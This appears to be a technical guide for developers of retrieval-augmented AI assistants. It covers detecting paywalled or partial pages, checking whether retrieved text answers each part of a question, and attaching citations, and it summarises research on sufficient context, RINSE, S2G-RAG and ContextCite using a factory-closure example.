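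### Detecting a partial page

Most of the evidence that a page is incomplete is available to the fetch tool before the model sees any text. A developer can have the tool run these checks in order:

1. **Check the server's response.** An error code is decisive. A redirect from an article to the site's homepage nearly always means that the article did not arrive, even if the code is 200.
2. **Measure the text.** The best simple rule that Zhang tested flags a page with fewer than 930 characters, a redirect to the homepage, or text similar to what the site returns for a made-up address. It caught 79% of unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of good ones.
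3. **Read the paywall markup.** Many publishers label subscriber-only articles with `isAccessibleForFree`, a property meant for search engines, and set it to false. They usually put it in a block of data called JSON-LD, which browsers do not display. The tool must read this block before it converts the page to plain text, because Chen and colleagues found that JSON-LD content never reached the answers of any of the three models they tested.
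4. **Look for login or subscription text.** "Subscribe to continue reading" is good evidence when it comes straight after the last paragraph. Elsewhere on the page it may only be an advertisement.
5. **Record the tool's own cuts.** The fetch tool described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for instance, returns at most 50,000 characters. A tool with such a limit can report exactly how much it removed.
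6. **Open suspicious pages in a full browser.** This recovers text that a script loads. In Zhang's simulation, opening only the flagged pages yielded about as much usable content as opening all of them, and took 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

No single check is enough to identify a paywalled fragment. Paywall markup describes the publisher's policy, but a tool may still get the whole article if the paywall is only a pop-up or the AI company has a licence. A short text may be a complete article. The factory page has paywall markup and ends with a subscription notice after two paragraphs, so its text is almost certainly a fragment.

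The checks will still miss some fragments, for instance when a site sends only the opening of an article, with no notice or markup to show that it is cut off. If the checks find nothing, the tool should therefore report that it found no sign of missing text, rather than that the page is complete.

### What the tool should return

For the factory report, the tool could return this:

```
status: PARTIAL
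reason: PAYWALL
evidence: markup gives isAccessibleForFree as false;
          subscription notice follows the last paragraph
received: headline and 2 paragraphs (96 words)
full length: unknown
last words: "... production will stop on 30 June."
missing: everything after paragraph 2
retrieved: 3 June, 10:42, live page
text: [the headline and two paragraphs]
```

This signals a failure that would otherwise go unsignalled. Sethi and colleagues suggest doing this as future work. They did not test it, but their results give good reason to expect that it would help. Zhang also recommends that fetch tools return a type of outcome with every page.

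Each field prevents a particular mistake. The reason for the cutoff lets the assistant tell the user about the paywall without guessing. The amount received and the last words show where the retrieved text ends, which helps the assistant avoid claiming that the report gives no reason for the closure. The tool should give the full length only if it has evidence, such as a word count in the page's markup. Otherwise it should return "unknown", because the assistant might repeat an estimate as fact.

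The search result from the other outlet needs a similar record:

```
status: SNIPPET_ONLY
received: one line of search text, including "about 400 jobs"
page opened: no
```

Without a record of the failed or cut-off fetch, the job figure appears alongside the newspaper's paragraphs, and the model can easily treat the two as equally well sourced. The record also indicates that the model can still open the page and find out where the figure came from.

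The software should keep the status fields separate from the page's text, for example in a structured reply whose fields the page's text cannot change. Otherwise, if a page contains the words "status: COMPLETE", by accident or on purpose, the model might treat them as the real status.

The instructions for using these fields belong mainly in the system prompt, where Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were more likely to follow them. For models like Haiku 4.5, the developer can repeat the most important instruction in the tool's reply. The prompt can also contain an evidence contract, which is a set of rules for wording the answer. A later section describes these rules.

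A developer who uses Sethi and colleagues' status line should add a third value, `PARTIAL`, so that the model does not have to either hide the gap or discard the fragment. Nobody has yet measured how well models use a third value. Until someone does, software can compare the model's line with the tool's own status and hold back any answer that begins with `OK` when the tool reported `PARTIAL`.

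## Working out which parts of the question the fragment answers

The model can tell from a `PARTIAL` status that some of the newspaper's report is missing, but not which of the user's questions the missing text would have answered. The user asked when the factory will close, how many jobs will be lost, and why. The assistant has to check each question against the text it received. Most researchers have instead studied whether retrieved text answers a question as a whole.

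### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that later work relies on. Retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question is about where someone was born. The model may combine facts from different passages but may not invent a link between them. For example, the text establishes where Bob was born if one passage says that his mother is Alice and another says that all Alice's children were born in New York, but not if it says only that his mother was born there.

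Software can apply this definition during a conversation because doing so doesn't require knowing the true answer. For the same reason, a text can be sufficient but wrong. The opening of the factory report is sufficient for the closing date even if a later paragraph says the company has postponed the closure.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to assign the labels. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them one by one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Given one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

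People had labelled about 45% of those cases insufficient. The table shows how five models handled the insufficient cases and how often the same models were wrong when the text was sufficient.

| Model | Correct, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
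| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

Wrong answers rose steeply for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all for GPT-4o. All three are 2024 models. There were only about 50 insufficient cases, so a single answer changes a figure by about two percentage points.

Retrieved text also seems to make models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when it had no retrieved text and 52% when it had some. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The higher figure appears to cover only the questions with insufficient text, and those may be harder, so the text may not explain the whole increase.

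The label has only two values, and incomplete text gets a 0, so the factory fragment would get the same label as a blank page. Joren and colleagues found that abstaining on every 0 would lose many correct answers, because the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly from insufficient text. Some of these answers came from the model's training or from a guess. In other cases the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model's training supplied the next. They therefore combined the label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2–10%.

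When a correct answer combines retrieved content with content the model recalled, a citation to the retrieved page covers only part of the answer. Joren and colleagues left a finer-grained score to future work.

### A check before the model answers

Telling the model to abstain is simpler than running a separate check, but it was unreliable in a test of 12 open models. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave each model 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 without, and told it to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text and refused up to 29.7% of the answerable ones. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the leading assistants.

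The insufficient texts were hard to recognise because they stayed on topic. To answer when the director of *Parasite* was born, for example, a system needs one passage that names the director and another that gives the birth year. Without the second passage, the text is still relevant but no longer contains the answer.

Chen and colleagues built a small program, RINSE, that scores the text before the main model writes anything. It adds up three measurements:

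- **Coverage.** RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in the retrieved text.
- **Answer-like text.** A small reading model checks whether any passage contains words that fit as an answer better than "no answer" does.
- **Combined reading.** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE compares the model's internal state with the states typical of sufficient and insufficient text.

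Across six datasets, RINSE scored 0.837, where guessing would score 0.5. This means that it gave a sufficient case a higher score than a related insufficient one about 84% of the time. It does not mean that RINSE would label 84% of questions correctly, because in practice it has no second case to compare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using the prompt from Joren and colleagues, scored 0.784. But Luna could answer only yes or no, so it often gave both cases the same label, and each tie counted as half a point.

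RINSE worked less well when used to decide whether the 12 models should answer at all. It reduced how often they answered questions with insufficient information from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced how often they answered answerable questions, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Its ranking score fell from 0.847 to 0.804 when Chen and colleagues added 20 unrelated passages to each case.

The most relevant test for cut-off articles used invented news stories with needed facts removed. RINSE scored 0.773 on these, and its coverage measurement alone scored 0.799. The search for answer-like text scored 0.508, close to guessing, because a news story still contains plausible answers after the right one is removed. If the factory fragment mentioned weak sales, for instance, they could be mistaken for the reason for the closure.

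RINSE still gives one score for the whole question. A developer could run it separately on the "when", "how many" and "why" parts, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

### Scoring each part separately

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a small pilot that comes much closer to the factory example. In each case, a model received some reference material and a three-part question. In one case, the three parts were whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the applicant needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough.

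Mohammadi used five such questions, on British immigration, international education and software, and paired each with six versions of the material. Three versions covered one part each, one covered the first two parts, one covered the first and third, and one covered everything. That made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Some versions made it easy for a model to infer something they didn't state. One said that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys, so a model could conclude that healthcare is then free.

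A judge model gave each part of each answer one of six verdicts, shown here with factory examples:

| Verdict | Did the material cover the part? | What the model did | Factory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the material only | "It will close on 30 June." |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added something unsupported | "It will close on 30 June, a year earlier than planned." |
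| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim | "The text I received gives no reason." |
| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim anyway | "It is closing because of its losses." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Did not answer | "I can't tell when it will close." |
| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds | "I can't discuss job losses." |

An added claim counts as unsupported even if it is true or hedged, as in "I don't know, but it is usually about costs." Saying nothing about an uncovered part counts as correct withholding. That makes sense for measuring whether the assistant invents claims, but it is too lenient for the factory answer, where the user needs to know that the reason is missing.

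Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and ran each case five times. With a basic prompt that only introduced the reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts (140 of 196) and Llama on 90% (161 of 178). When Mohammadi added an instruction to "Answer only from the reference material above" and to point out any part that the material did not cover, the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Haiku never withheld an answer that the material contained, but with the added instruction Llama did so for 7% of covered parts.

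The remaining failure, which was harder to see, was that both models sometimes stated a covered answer more strongly than the material did. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and a test score that most programmes require became the score that the applicant needs. The factory answer has the same fault if it drops a condition such as "unless the company finds a buyer". An instruction to stay within the material does not clearly rule this out, because the model has added no new fact.

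The instruction worked much better here than in the RINSE experiment, where several models of about Llama's size answered most of the questions they should have declined. One likely reason is that Mohammadi's gaps were clearer, because the three parts required different knowledge, while Chen and colleagues used near-misses. Mohammadi cites earlier work by Yohanes Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. It may also help that a model can withhold one part and still be useful, but neither experiment tested this.

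The pilot is too small to settle such questions. One person wrote all 30 cases and the scoring rules and did all the hand labelling. The cases used short prepared notes rather than cut-off web pages. With the instruction, Haiku scored so close to perfect that these cases couldn't distinguish it from a better model.

### How much the judge matters

Haiku also served as the judge, so Mohammadi had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the same answers again:

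| Answering model and prompt | Unsupported claims: Haiku judge | Unsupported claims: Sonnet judge | Added claims: Haiku judge | Added claims: Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

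The instruction still has an effect when the judge changes, but the rates of added claims are no longer low. By Sonnet's judgments, both models still added something unsupported to more than a sixth of the parts they could answer.

Changing the judge also changed the comparison between the two models. With the basic prompt and Haiku as judge, Haiku handled 0.54 of the parts correctly and Llama 0.44, a difference just large enough to be statistically reliable. With Sonnet as judge, the figures were 0.30 and 0.32, no real difference. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it also graded Llama's leniently, and the data are not enough to separate favouritism from general leniency. There was no judge from another company.

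People find the same cases hard. Mohammadi's labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts before a verdict for added claims was introduced, and on 18 of 30 afterward. With clearer rules, and on answers written under the instruction, agreement was 20 of 30 for Haiku and 22 of 30 for Sonnet. Some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes, such as marking a close paraphrase as an added claim.

RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic score, did worse. It measures the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. The statement "I don't have that information" has no support in the text, so it lowers the score even when the model should write it. RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 answers in a hand-labelled sample, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. Tuning an assistant to raise this score could teach it to leave out notices about missing text.

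### Turning a gap into another search

Once the assistant knows exactly what is missing, it can look for it. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, trained a small model to read the question and the evidence collected so far, decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and describe any gap in four fixed fields. For the factory, its output might be:

```
{
  "sufficient": false,
  "gap items": [
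    {
      "category": "attribute",
      "target": "factory closure",
      "slot": "reason",
      "description": "Why the company is closing the factory"
    }
  ]
}
```

Software adds the target and slot to the original question to make the next search query. Another model then selects useful sentences from the results by number, so it cannot reword them. The cycle repeats up to four times. The small model has to judge from the collected evidence alone, even if it could answer from its training.

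On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the full system gave exactly the expected answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% without the model that finds gaps. With an untrained version of that model, the system reached 39.2%, so most of the benefit came from having the check and the gap list rather than from training the model. Searches built from the fixed fields did slightly better than searches built from a free description of the gap.

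S2G-RAG answers when its searches run out even if it still rates the evidence insufficient, which is a serious flaw for honest reporting. When asked for a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York, it still rated its evidence insufficient after four rounds but answered "Cold Spring Historic District", which was wrong. It had a description of what was missing but did not use it in the answer. An assistant should pass a description of any remaining gaps to the step that writes the answer.

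Google has since extended the sufficient-context label in a similar way. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe a hospital doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so a checking model detects the gap and the system searches again for words such as "rashes". Google reports 90.1% accuracy on a test with several document collections, but the announcement does not show how much the gap check contributed.

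### Answering at a coarser level

A fragment may also answer a question less precisely than the user asked it. Suppose the newspaper's second paragraph had said that the company blamed "market conditions". That partly answers "why", but not whether the cause was a lost contract, cheap imports or falling demand.

Models handle this situation badly. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) use that name, short for "Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence", for the mistake of giving a specific answer when the text supports only a category. They asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them pages that named the exact disease, only its broader family, or neither. For example, a page might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia (high levels of fats in the blood) when the expected answer was one inherited form of it. Each question offered five diseases and a "not enough information"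 option.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained less when the page named only the disease's family than when it named neither the disease nor its family. The difference was 13.8 percentage points after adjusting for how often the models abstained without any page. When they answered, they were right 84–95% of the time if the page gave the disease's exact name, but only 45–59% of the time if it gave the family name. Editing the pages confirmed that the family name caused the drop in abstention. Replacing the disease's name with its family name led to 17.4 percentage points less abstention than deleting the sentence that named the disease.

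Telling the models not to answer from a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on the family pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. So the models had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of page apart. A model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate on the family pages than one with 7 billion.

Rayeed and colleagues propose that a system answer directly only if the page names the answer. Otherwise it should find the relevant family, look up its members in a reference list, and return that list if no single candidate stands out. In their tests, this method found the right disease only 26.8% of the time, mainly because the system often picked the wrong family. Reasons for factory closures have no such reference list, so the assistant would have to report the category itself.

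In a small test without answer options, the models answered with the category for 17.5–45.0% of the family pages. Rayeed and colleagues treat this as a form of the same mistake, because the models presented the category as the complete answer. But the prompt told them to reply with one disease name only, so they couldn't explain. When an assistant can explain, an answer such as "The company blames market conditions, but the text I received doesn't go into detail" would be accurate and useful.

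*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method for writing such answers. The model splits its draft into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, it writes progressively less specific versions. For example, it could change "Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897" to "born in July 1897", then to "born in 1897", and finally drop the claim. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold, and the model rewrites the answer from the versions kept. On a combined measure of errors and information retained, this method did up to 35.61% better than deleting doubtful claims.

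The method depends on the model's confidence, which may come entirely from training. For a partly retrieved page, a developer should replace the confidence score with a check that the fragment supports each version. Nobody has tested this change, but it would address the failure in Mohammadi's pilot because it moves a claim towards what the text supports instead of beyond it.

### The factory question, part by part

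The assistant can now work through the factory question in four steps.

The assistant can answer "when", "how many" and "why" separately because each needs different facts. Some questions can't be split this way, even if they seem to have parts. If the user had asked how many weeks' notice the workers got, the assistant would need both the announcement date and the closing date. It could report one date, but that would not answer the question.

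For each part of the question, the model should point to the words in the text that answer it, including any conditions attached to them. If no words answer it, the part is uncovered, regardless of what the model learned in training. The company's past losses therefore do not count as evidence for "why".

**List the gaps.** Each gap should be specific enough to search for:

| Part | Newspaper fragment | Other retrieved text | Gap | Next step |
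|---|---|---|---|---|
| When? | 30 June | – | None in the text received | Answer |
| How many jobs? | Nothing | Search snippet: "about 400 jobs" | Where the figure comes from | Open the other outlet's page |
| Why? | Nothing | Nothing | The company's stated reason | Search for it |

Another search is worthwhile when the gap is specific and another source could plausibly fill it. Both are true here, since only the reason for the closure is missing and a company that closes a factory usually makes a public statement. The assistant should open the other outlet's page first, because that takes only one fetch, and can then run one or two searches for the reason. Fetching the newspaper's page again would probably return the same two paragraphs.

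If those searches find nothing, the assistant should give the date and the job figure and say that it did not find the reason. If it finds only a general explanation, it should state that explanation only as specifically as the source does. It should leave a part of the question unanswered when any answer would be a guess. For example, if the user had asked whether a recent strike caused the closure, the sources would support neither "yes" nor "no".

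The software should save this table and give it to the model with the retrieved text when the model writes the answer. It can then compare the finished answer with the table. If the answer gives a reason for the closure while "why" is still listed as a gap, the software can send the answer back to the model for correction before the user sees it.

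## Attaching sources to individual spans of the answer

The table of gaps links each part of the factory question to the words that answer it. The model can easily lose those links when it turns the table into prose, because one sentence may draw on two sources. Developers can have the model mark its sources as it writes, or have it write only from quotations it has already selected. Some providers' software returns the links as data. A second program can match finished sentences to passages, or remove passages and measure whether the model becomes less likely to write a given sentence.

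### Citations the model writes itself

In the simplest method, the developer gives each piece of retrieved text an ID, and the model writes that ID after the statement it supports. The factory material might look like this:

```
[N0] newspaper, headline: Company to close factory
[N1] newspaper, paragraph 1: ...
[N2] newspaper, paragraph 2: ... The company said production
     will stop on 30 June.
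[S1] other outlet, search snippet: ... about 400 jobs ...
```

The prompt then specifies the exact form of a citation, where it goes, and what the model should do when no source supports a claim. After the model writes the answer, software extracts the IDs, checks them against the list it issued, and turns them into links.

OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends that most systems cite blocks of a source, such as paragraphs, because citing a whole document is imprecise and citing a range of lines is harder for the model. It also advises developers to use a citation format close to the one OpenAI's models learned in training. Unfamiliar formats cause more mistakes, especially when the task is hard or the model has little room to reason.

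*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) supports the choice of paragraphs. It compared source units from single sentences up to several paragraphs, using four models and keeping the total amount of cited text equal. Citation quality was lowest with single sentences and peaked with paragraphs, a gain of 2–97% with a median of 40%. The size of the unit made almost no difference to whether the answers were correct. Sentences often depend on their neighbours. In one example, the name Alberic III was in one unit and the relationship described in the answer was in another, so no single unit supported the answer, although it was correct.

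These results are about the size of the cited passage, not how much of the answer each citation covers. A developer can use whole paragraphs as source units and still have the model attach citations to individual clauses of its answer.

When retrieval returns only part of a source, the missing paragraphs have no IDs. If the model cites `[N3]`, the software can reject the citation because it never issued that ID. But if the model writes `[N2]` after a statement about the company's losses, the citation will pass the check even if that paragraph doesn't support it. OpenAI's sample prompts include an instruction to cite only sources that directly support the text, but the model may not follow it.

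### Selecting quotations first

A stricter method separates reading from writing:

1. The model copies out the words that answer each part of the question, with their IDs.
2. Software checks that every quotation appears word for word in the retrieved text, and asks the model to try again if one does not.
3. The model writes the answer with only the question, the quotations and the list of gaps in its context.
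4. Each sentence carries the IDs of the quotations it uses.

In the factory example, the model would find quotations for "when" and "how many" but none for "why". The empty entry makes the gap obvious before the model starts writing. The model still has what it learned in training, so it can still add the losses in the third step.

The closest evidence comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which traced mistakes through three open "deep research" systems. In these systems, several models search the web, take notes and write a long report. The search component of Nvidia's AI-Q produced both word-for-word snippets and summaries. Of the snippets, 3.8% had a mistake, compared with 62.0% of the summary sentences.

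That comparison probably makes quotation look better than it is. AI-Q's summaries combined all the documents a search returned. In another system, MS-Agent, the search component summarised one document at a time, and its summaries had fewer mistakes than its snippets (0.9% versus 6.4%). The scoring also favoured snippets, which could fail only by losing necessary context, while summaries could also fail because of their citations. For a single short fragment, a careful summary may be about as reliable as a quotation, though the quotation is easier to check.

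Hirsch and colleagues also changed how the systems wrote their reports, giving the main model raw snippets instead of another model's notes and telling it to avoid uncited information. As a result, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5%, and the reports did not get worse.

A short quotation can leave out a condition such as "unless the company finds a buyer". Requiring quotations to be whole sentences prevents this, unless the condition is in a later paragraph that was not retrieved.

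The quotations can also come after each sentence. *SAFE* (2025) pairs each sentence of an answer with quotations from the source while the model is still writing the answer. A system that works this way could stop at the first sentence without a quotation, before the model builds further claims on it.

### What the providers' interfaces return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all return citations as data alongside the answer, so the developer doesn't have to extract them from the text. Anthropic's citations identify the words in the source, while OpenAI's and Google's identify a place in the answer.

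With the feature described in Anthropic's *Citations*, software divides a plain-text document into sentences, and Claude cites one or more of them. The response arrives in blocks of text, each with its own citations. The block for the closing date might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "The factory will close on 30 June.",
  "citations": [
    {
      "type": "char_location",
      "cited_text": "The company said production will stop on 30 June.",
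      "document_index": 0,
      "document_title": "Newspaper report",
      "start_char_index": 528,
      "end_char_index": 577
    }
  ]
}
```

The two numbers show that the quotation runs from character 528 of the retrieved text up to, but not including, character 577. Claude outputs only a reference to the passage, and the software fills in the quotation, so Claude cannot misquote it.

OpenAI and Google return an object called `url_citation`, which contains the page's address and title and the start and end positions of a span in the answer. One of Google's sample programs prints words from the answer on a line labelled "Cited text", and a developer who displayed them as a quotation from the source would mislead readers. OpenAI's web search guide describes the positions as the place in the answer where the model used the source, but its developer reference describes them as the position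 of the citation itself. A developer should therefore check whether the span covers the statement or only the link.

| Interface | Location in the answer | What it returns from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | A block of text | The exact passage and its position |
| Anthropic, web search | A block of text | Up to 150 characters of the passage |
| OpenAI, web search | Start and end characters | Address and title |
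| Google, search | Start and end characters | Address and title |

The 150-character limit comes from Anthropic's *Web search tool*, where citations are always on. For pages that Claude fetches, citations are off unless the developer turns them on. Developers who use their own fetch tool can also get citations by passing the results to Claude as citable blocks.

None of these citation objects has a field for how much of the page was retrieved, so the developer has to match each citation with the fetch tool's record, using the document number or the address, and copy the `PARTIAL` status to the link.

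Anthropic's document format has two features that help with fragments. Claude can read the `context` field but cannot cite it, so developers can put the fetch status there without it being cited as part of the newspaper's report. Developers can also split the text into blocks themselves instead of leaving that to the software. If the headline and each paragraph are separate blocks, the citation's block number shows which one Claude cited.

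Anthropic also warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a structured data format, may produce few or no citations. This could affect a developer who asks Claude to fill in the table of gaps as JSON. Asking for one line of plain text per field avoids the problem, but Anthropic still does not guarantee a citation for every value.

### Matching finished sentences to passages

A second pass can look for support after the model has written the answer. It uses an entailment test, which asks whether a statement must be true if the passage is true. A typical program works in four steps:

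1. It splits the answer into sentences, or into clauses if a sentence makes several claims.
2. It picks the most similar retrieved passages for each one.
3. A small classifier or a language model tests whether those passages entail the statement.
4. The program links the statement to the passages that pass, and flags any statement that has none.

The first step changes the result for the factory answer. Tested as a whole, "The factory will close on 30 June, with the loss of about 400 jobs" fails against the newspaper's paragraph, which has no job figure, and against the snippet, which has no date. Each clause passes when the program tests it separately.

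*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic measures of citation support on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. People had judged 6,616 of the citations to support the statement fully, 1,445 partly and 4,620 not at all. Even the best measures had trouble identifying the partly supported statements.

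Most of these tools could read only 512 tokens at a time, so Zhang and colleagues cut the cited pages into chunks of up to 150 words. Similarity measures were better at finding the best passage in a large pool than entailment models, which tended to be confused by irrelevant text. This is a good reason to use similarity in the second step and entailment in the third. The tools date from 2024 or earlier, and current language models may do better.

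The method Hirsch and colleagues used to find mistakes avoids the problem of split support. GPT-5 mini, a language model, extracts every span of the retrieved text that supports a sentence, even in part. Software confirms that each span appears there word for word. The model then tests whether the spans *together* entail the sentence. If they do not, the sentence contains something the sources do not support.

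If the sentence passes, the method removes any spans that had no citation of their own and repeats the test. It then keeps only the spans whose sources the sentence cites, and tests once more. The first test the sentence fails shows whether the model made something up, relied on uncited notes or left out a citation. The method's results matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sentences, so it is useful for finding likely mistakes but not reliable enough to decide individual cases.

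When only a fragment of an article was retrieved, the program should compare the answer only with the text that reached the model. If it downloads the article again through a subscriber's account, it may find support in paragraphs the model never received. Searching the web after the model has answered creates a similar problem. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, an early system that searched for evidence this way and then edited unsupported statements. If such a search finds another page that reports the company's losses, the assistant can cite that page, but it should not suggest that the newspaper reported them.

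### Citing while writing or afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between methods that write citations along with the answer and methods that add them to a finished draft. Nearly all the methods were tested with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows results for the basic version of each approach that retrieved sources, with the score for citing while writing listed first.

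| Dataset | Correctness | Coverage | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.62 | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 3.0 / 2.8 |

Coverage is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer. Correctness combines a similar measure with precision, the share of the answer's citations that are right. Citing afterwards produced better coverage on all four datasets, though the difference on REASONS was tiny. It improved correctness only on ALCE, and only slightly.

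For most high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. They recommend citing during writing when precision matters most. Two librarians checked a sample and found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing. But 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing contained a citation that was made up or came from outside the reference collection. These averages include methods that had no retrieved text to cite.

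Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. On FEVER, one method scored 0.27 for coverage and 0.88 for recall, although the two metrics have almost identical definitions. On ALCE, a method that added citations without retrieving anything scored 0.88 for correctness, more than twice as high as any method with retrieval. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most. The results are reasonable evidence that a second pass adds citations, but they only weakly suggest that those citations are better.

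When a page is only partly retrieved, adding citations can mislead readers. If a second pass cites a loosely related paragraph for a statement the model recalled from memory, the statement looks retrieved. A developer can combine the two approaches by having the model cite as it writes and then running an entailment test on the result. The second pass can remove bad citations, but it should flag uncited statements instead of searching for sources to attach.

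Citing while writing takes less compute because it needs only one pass, but it depends on the model following the required format. *C²-Cite* (2026) also uses a single pass, and trains the model to connect each citation marker more closely with the content it refers to.

### Measuring influence by removing passages

An entailment test compares two texts, so it cannot show whether a passage affected what the model wrote. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate this by removing parts of the context and measuring how likely the model is to write the same statement again. The method works as follows:

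1. Split the context into *d* passages, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, with every subset equally likely. Record it as a list *v* of ones and zeros, with 1 for each passage kept and 0 for each one removed.
3. Run the model on the shortened context and read off the probability *f(v)* that it would write the original statement word for word, given the question and the answer up to that point. The model only scores the existing words and writes nothing new.
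4. Convert the probability to log-odds, log(*f* / (1 − *f*)). Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a simple sum.
5. Repeat with other random subsets, then fit this formula to the results:

```
log-odds ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd
```

Each weight *w* estimates how much its passage raised the log-odds of the statement. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets the smallest ones to zero, producing a sparse model in which only a few passages have any weight. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even in a long context.

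In this example, the statement is "The factory will close on 30 June", and the context contains three passages: the newspaper's headline, the paragraph with the date, and the other outlet's snippet about jobs. Three passages have only eight subsets, so the example uses them all. The probabilities are invented.

| Headline | Date paragraph | Job snippet | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
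| – | – | – | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Kept | – | – | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| – | – | Kept | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Kept | – | Kept | 0.03 | −3.5 |
| – | Kept | – | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| – | Kept | Kept | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Kept | Kept | – | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Kept | Kept | Kept | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Because the table includes every subset, the weights before the penalty are differences between averages. The log-odds average 1.8 when the context includes the date paragraph and −4.1 when it does not, so that paragraph's weight is 5.9. The headline's weight is 0.9 and the snippet's is 0.1. Suppose the penalty takes 0.2 off each weight and sets any weight below 0.2 to zero. The final weights are then 5.7 for the date paragraph, 0.7 for the headline and 0 for the snippet. A weight of 5.7 means the paragraph multiplies the odds of the statement by about 300, so it is almost certainly where the model got the date.

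If the probability of the sentence "The company made losses last year" stays between 0.19 and 0.20 whichever passages the model receives, all three weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend the method to give this result when a model answers from its training, because the statement then didn't come from any of the passages.

ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small models. In one example, 32 random subsets of the context were enough to estimate how much each of its 98 sentences affected the response, and two sentences accounted for most of it. With 32 subsets, ContextCite consistently matched or beat alternatives such as removing one sentence at a time and comparing sentences by similarity. Another alternative, attention, measures how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. It did nearly as well as ContextCite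 with Llama 3 but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

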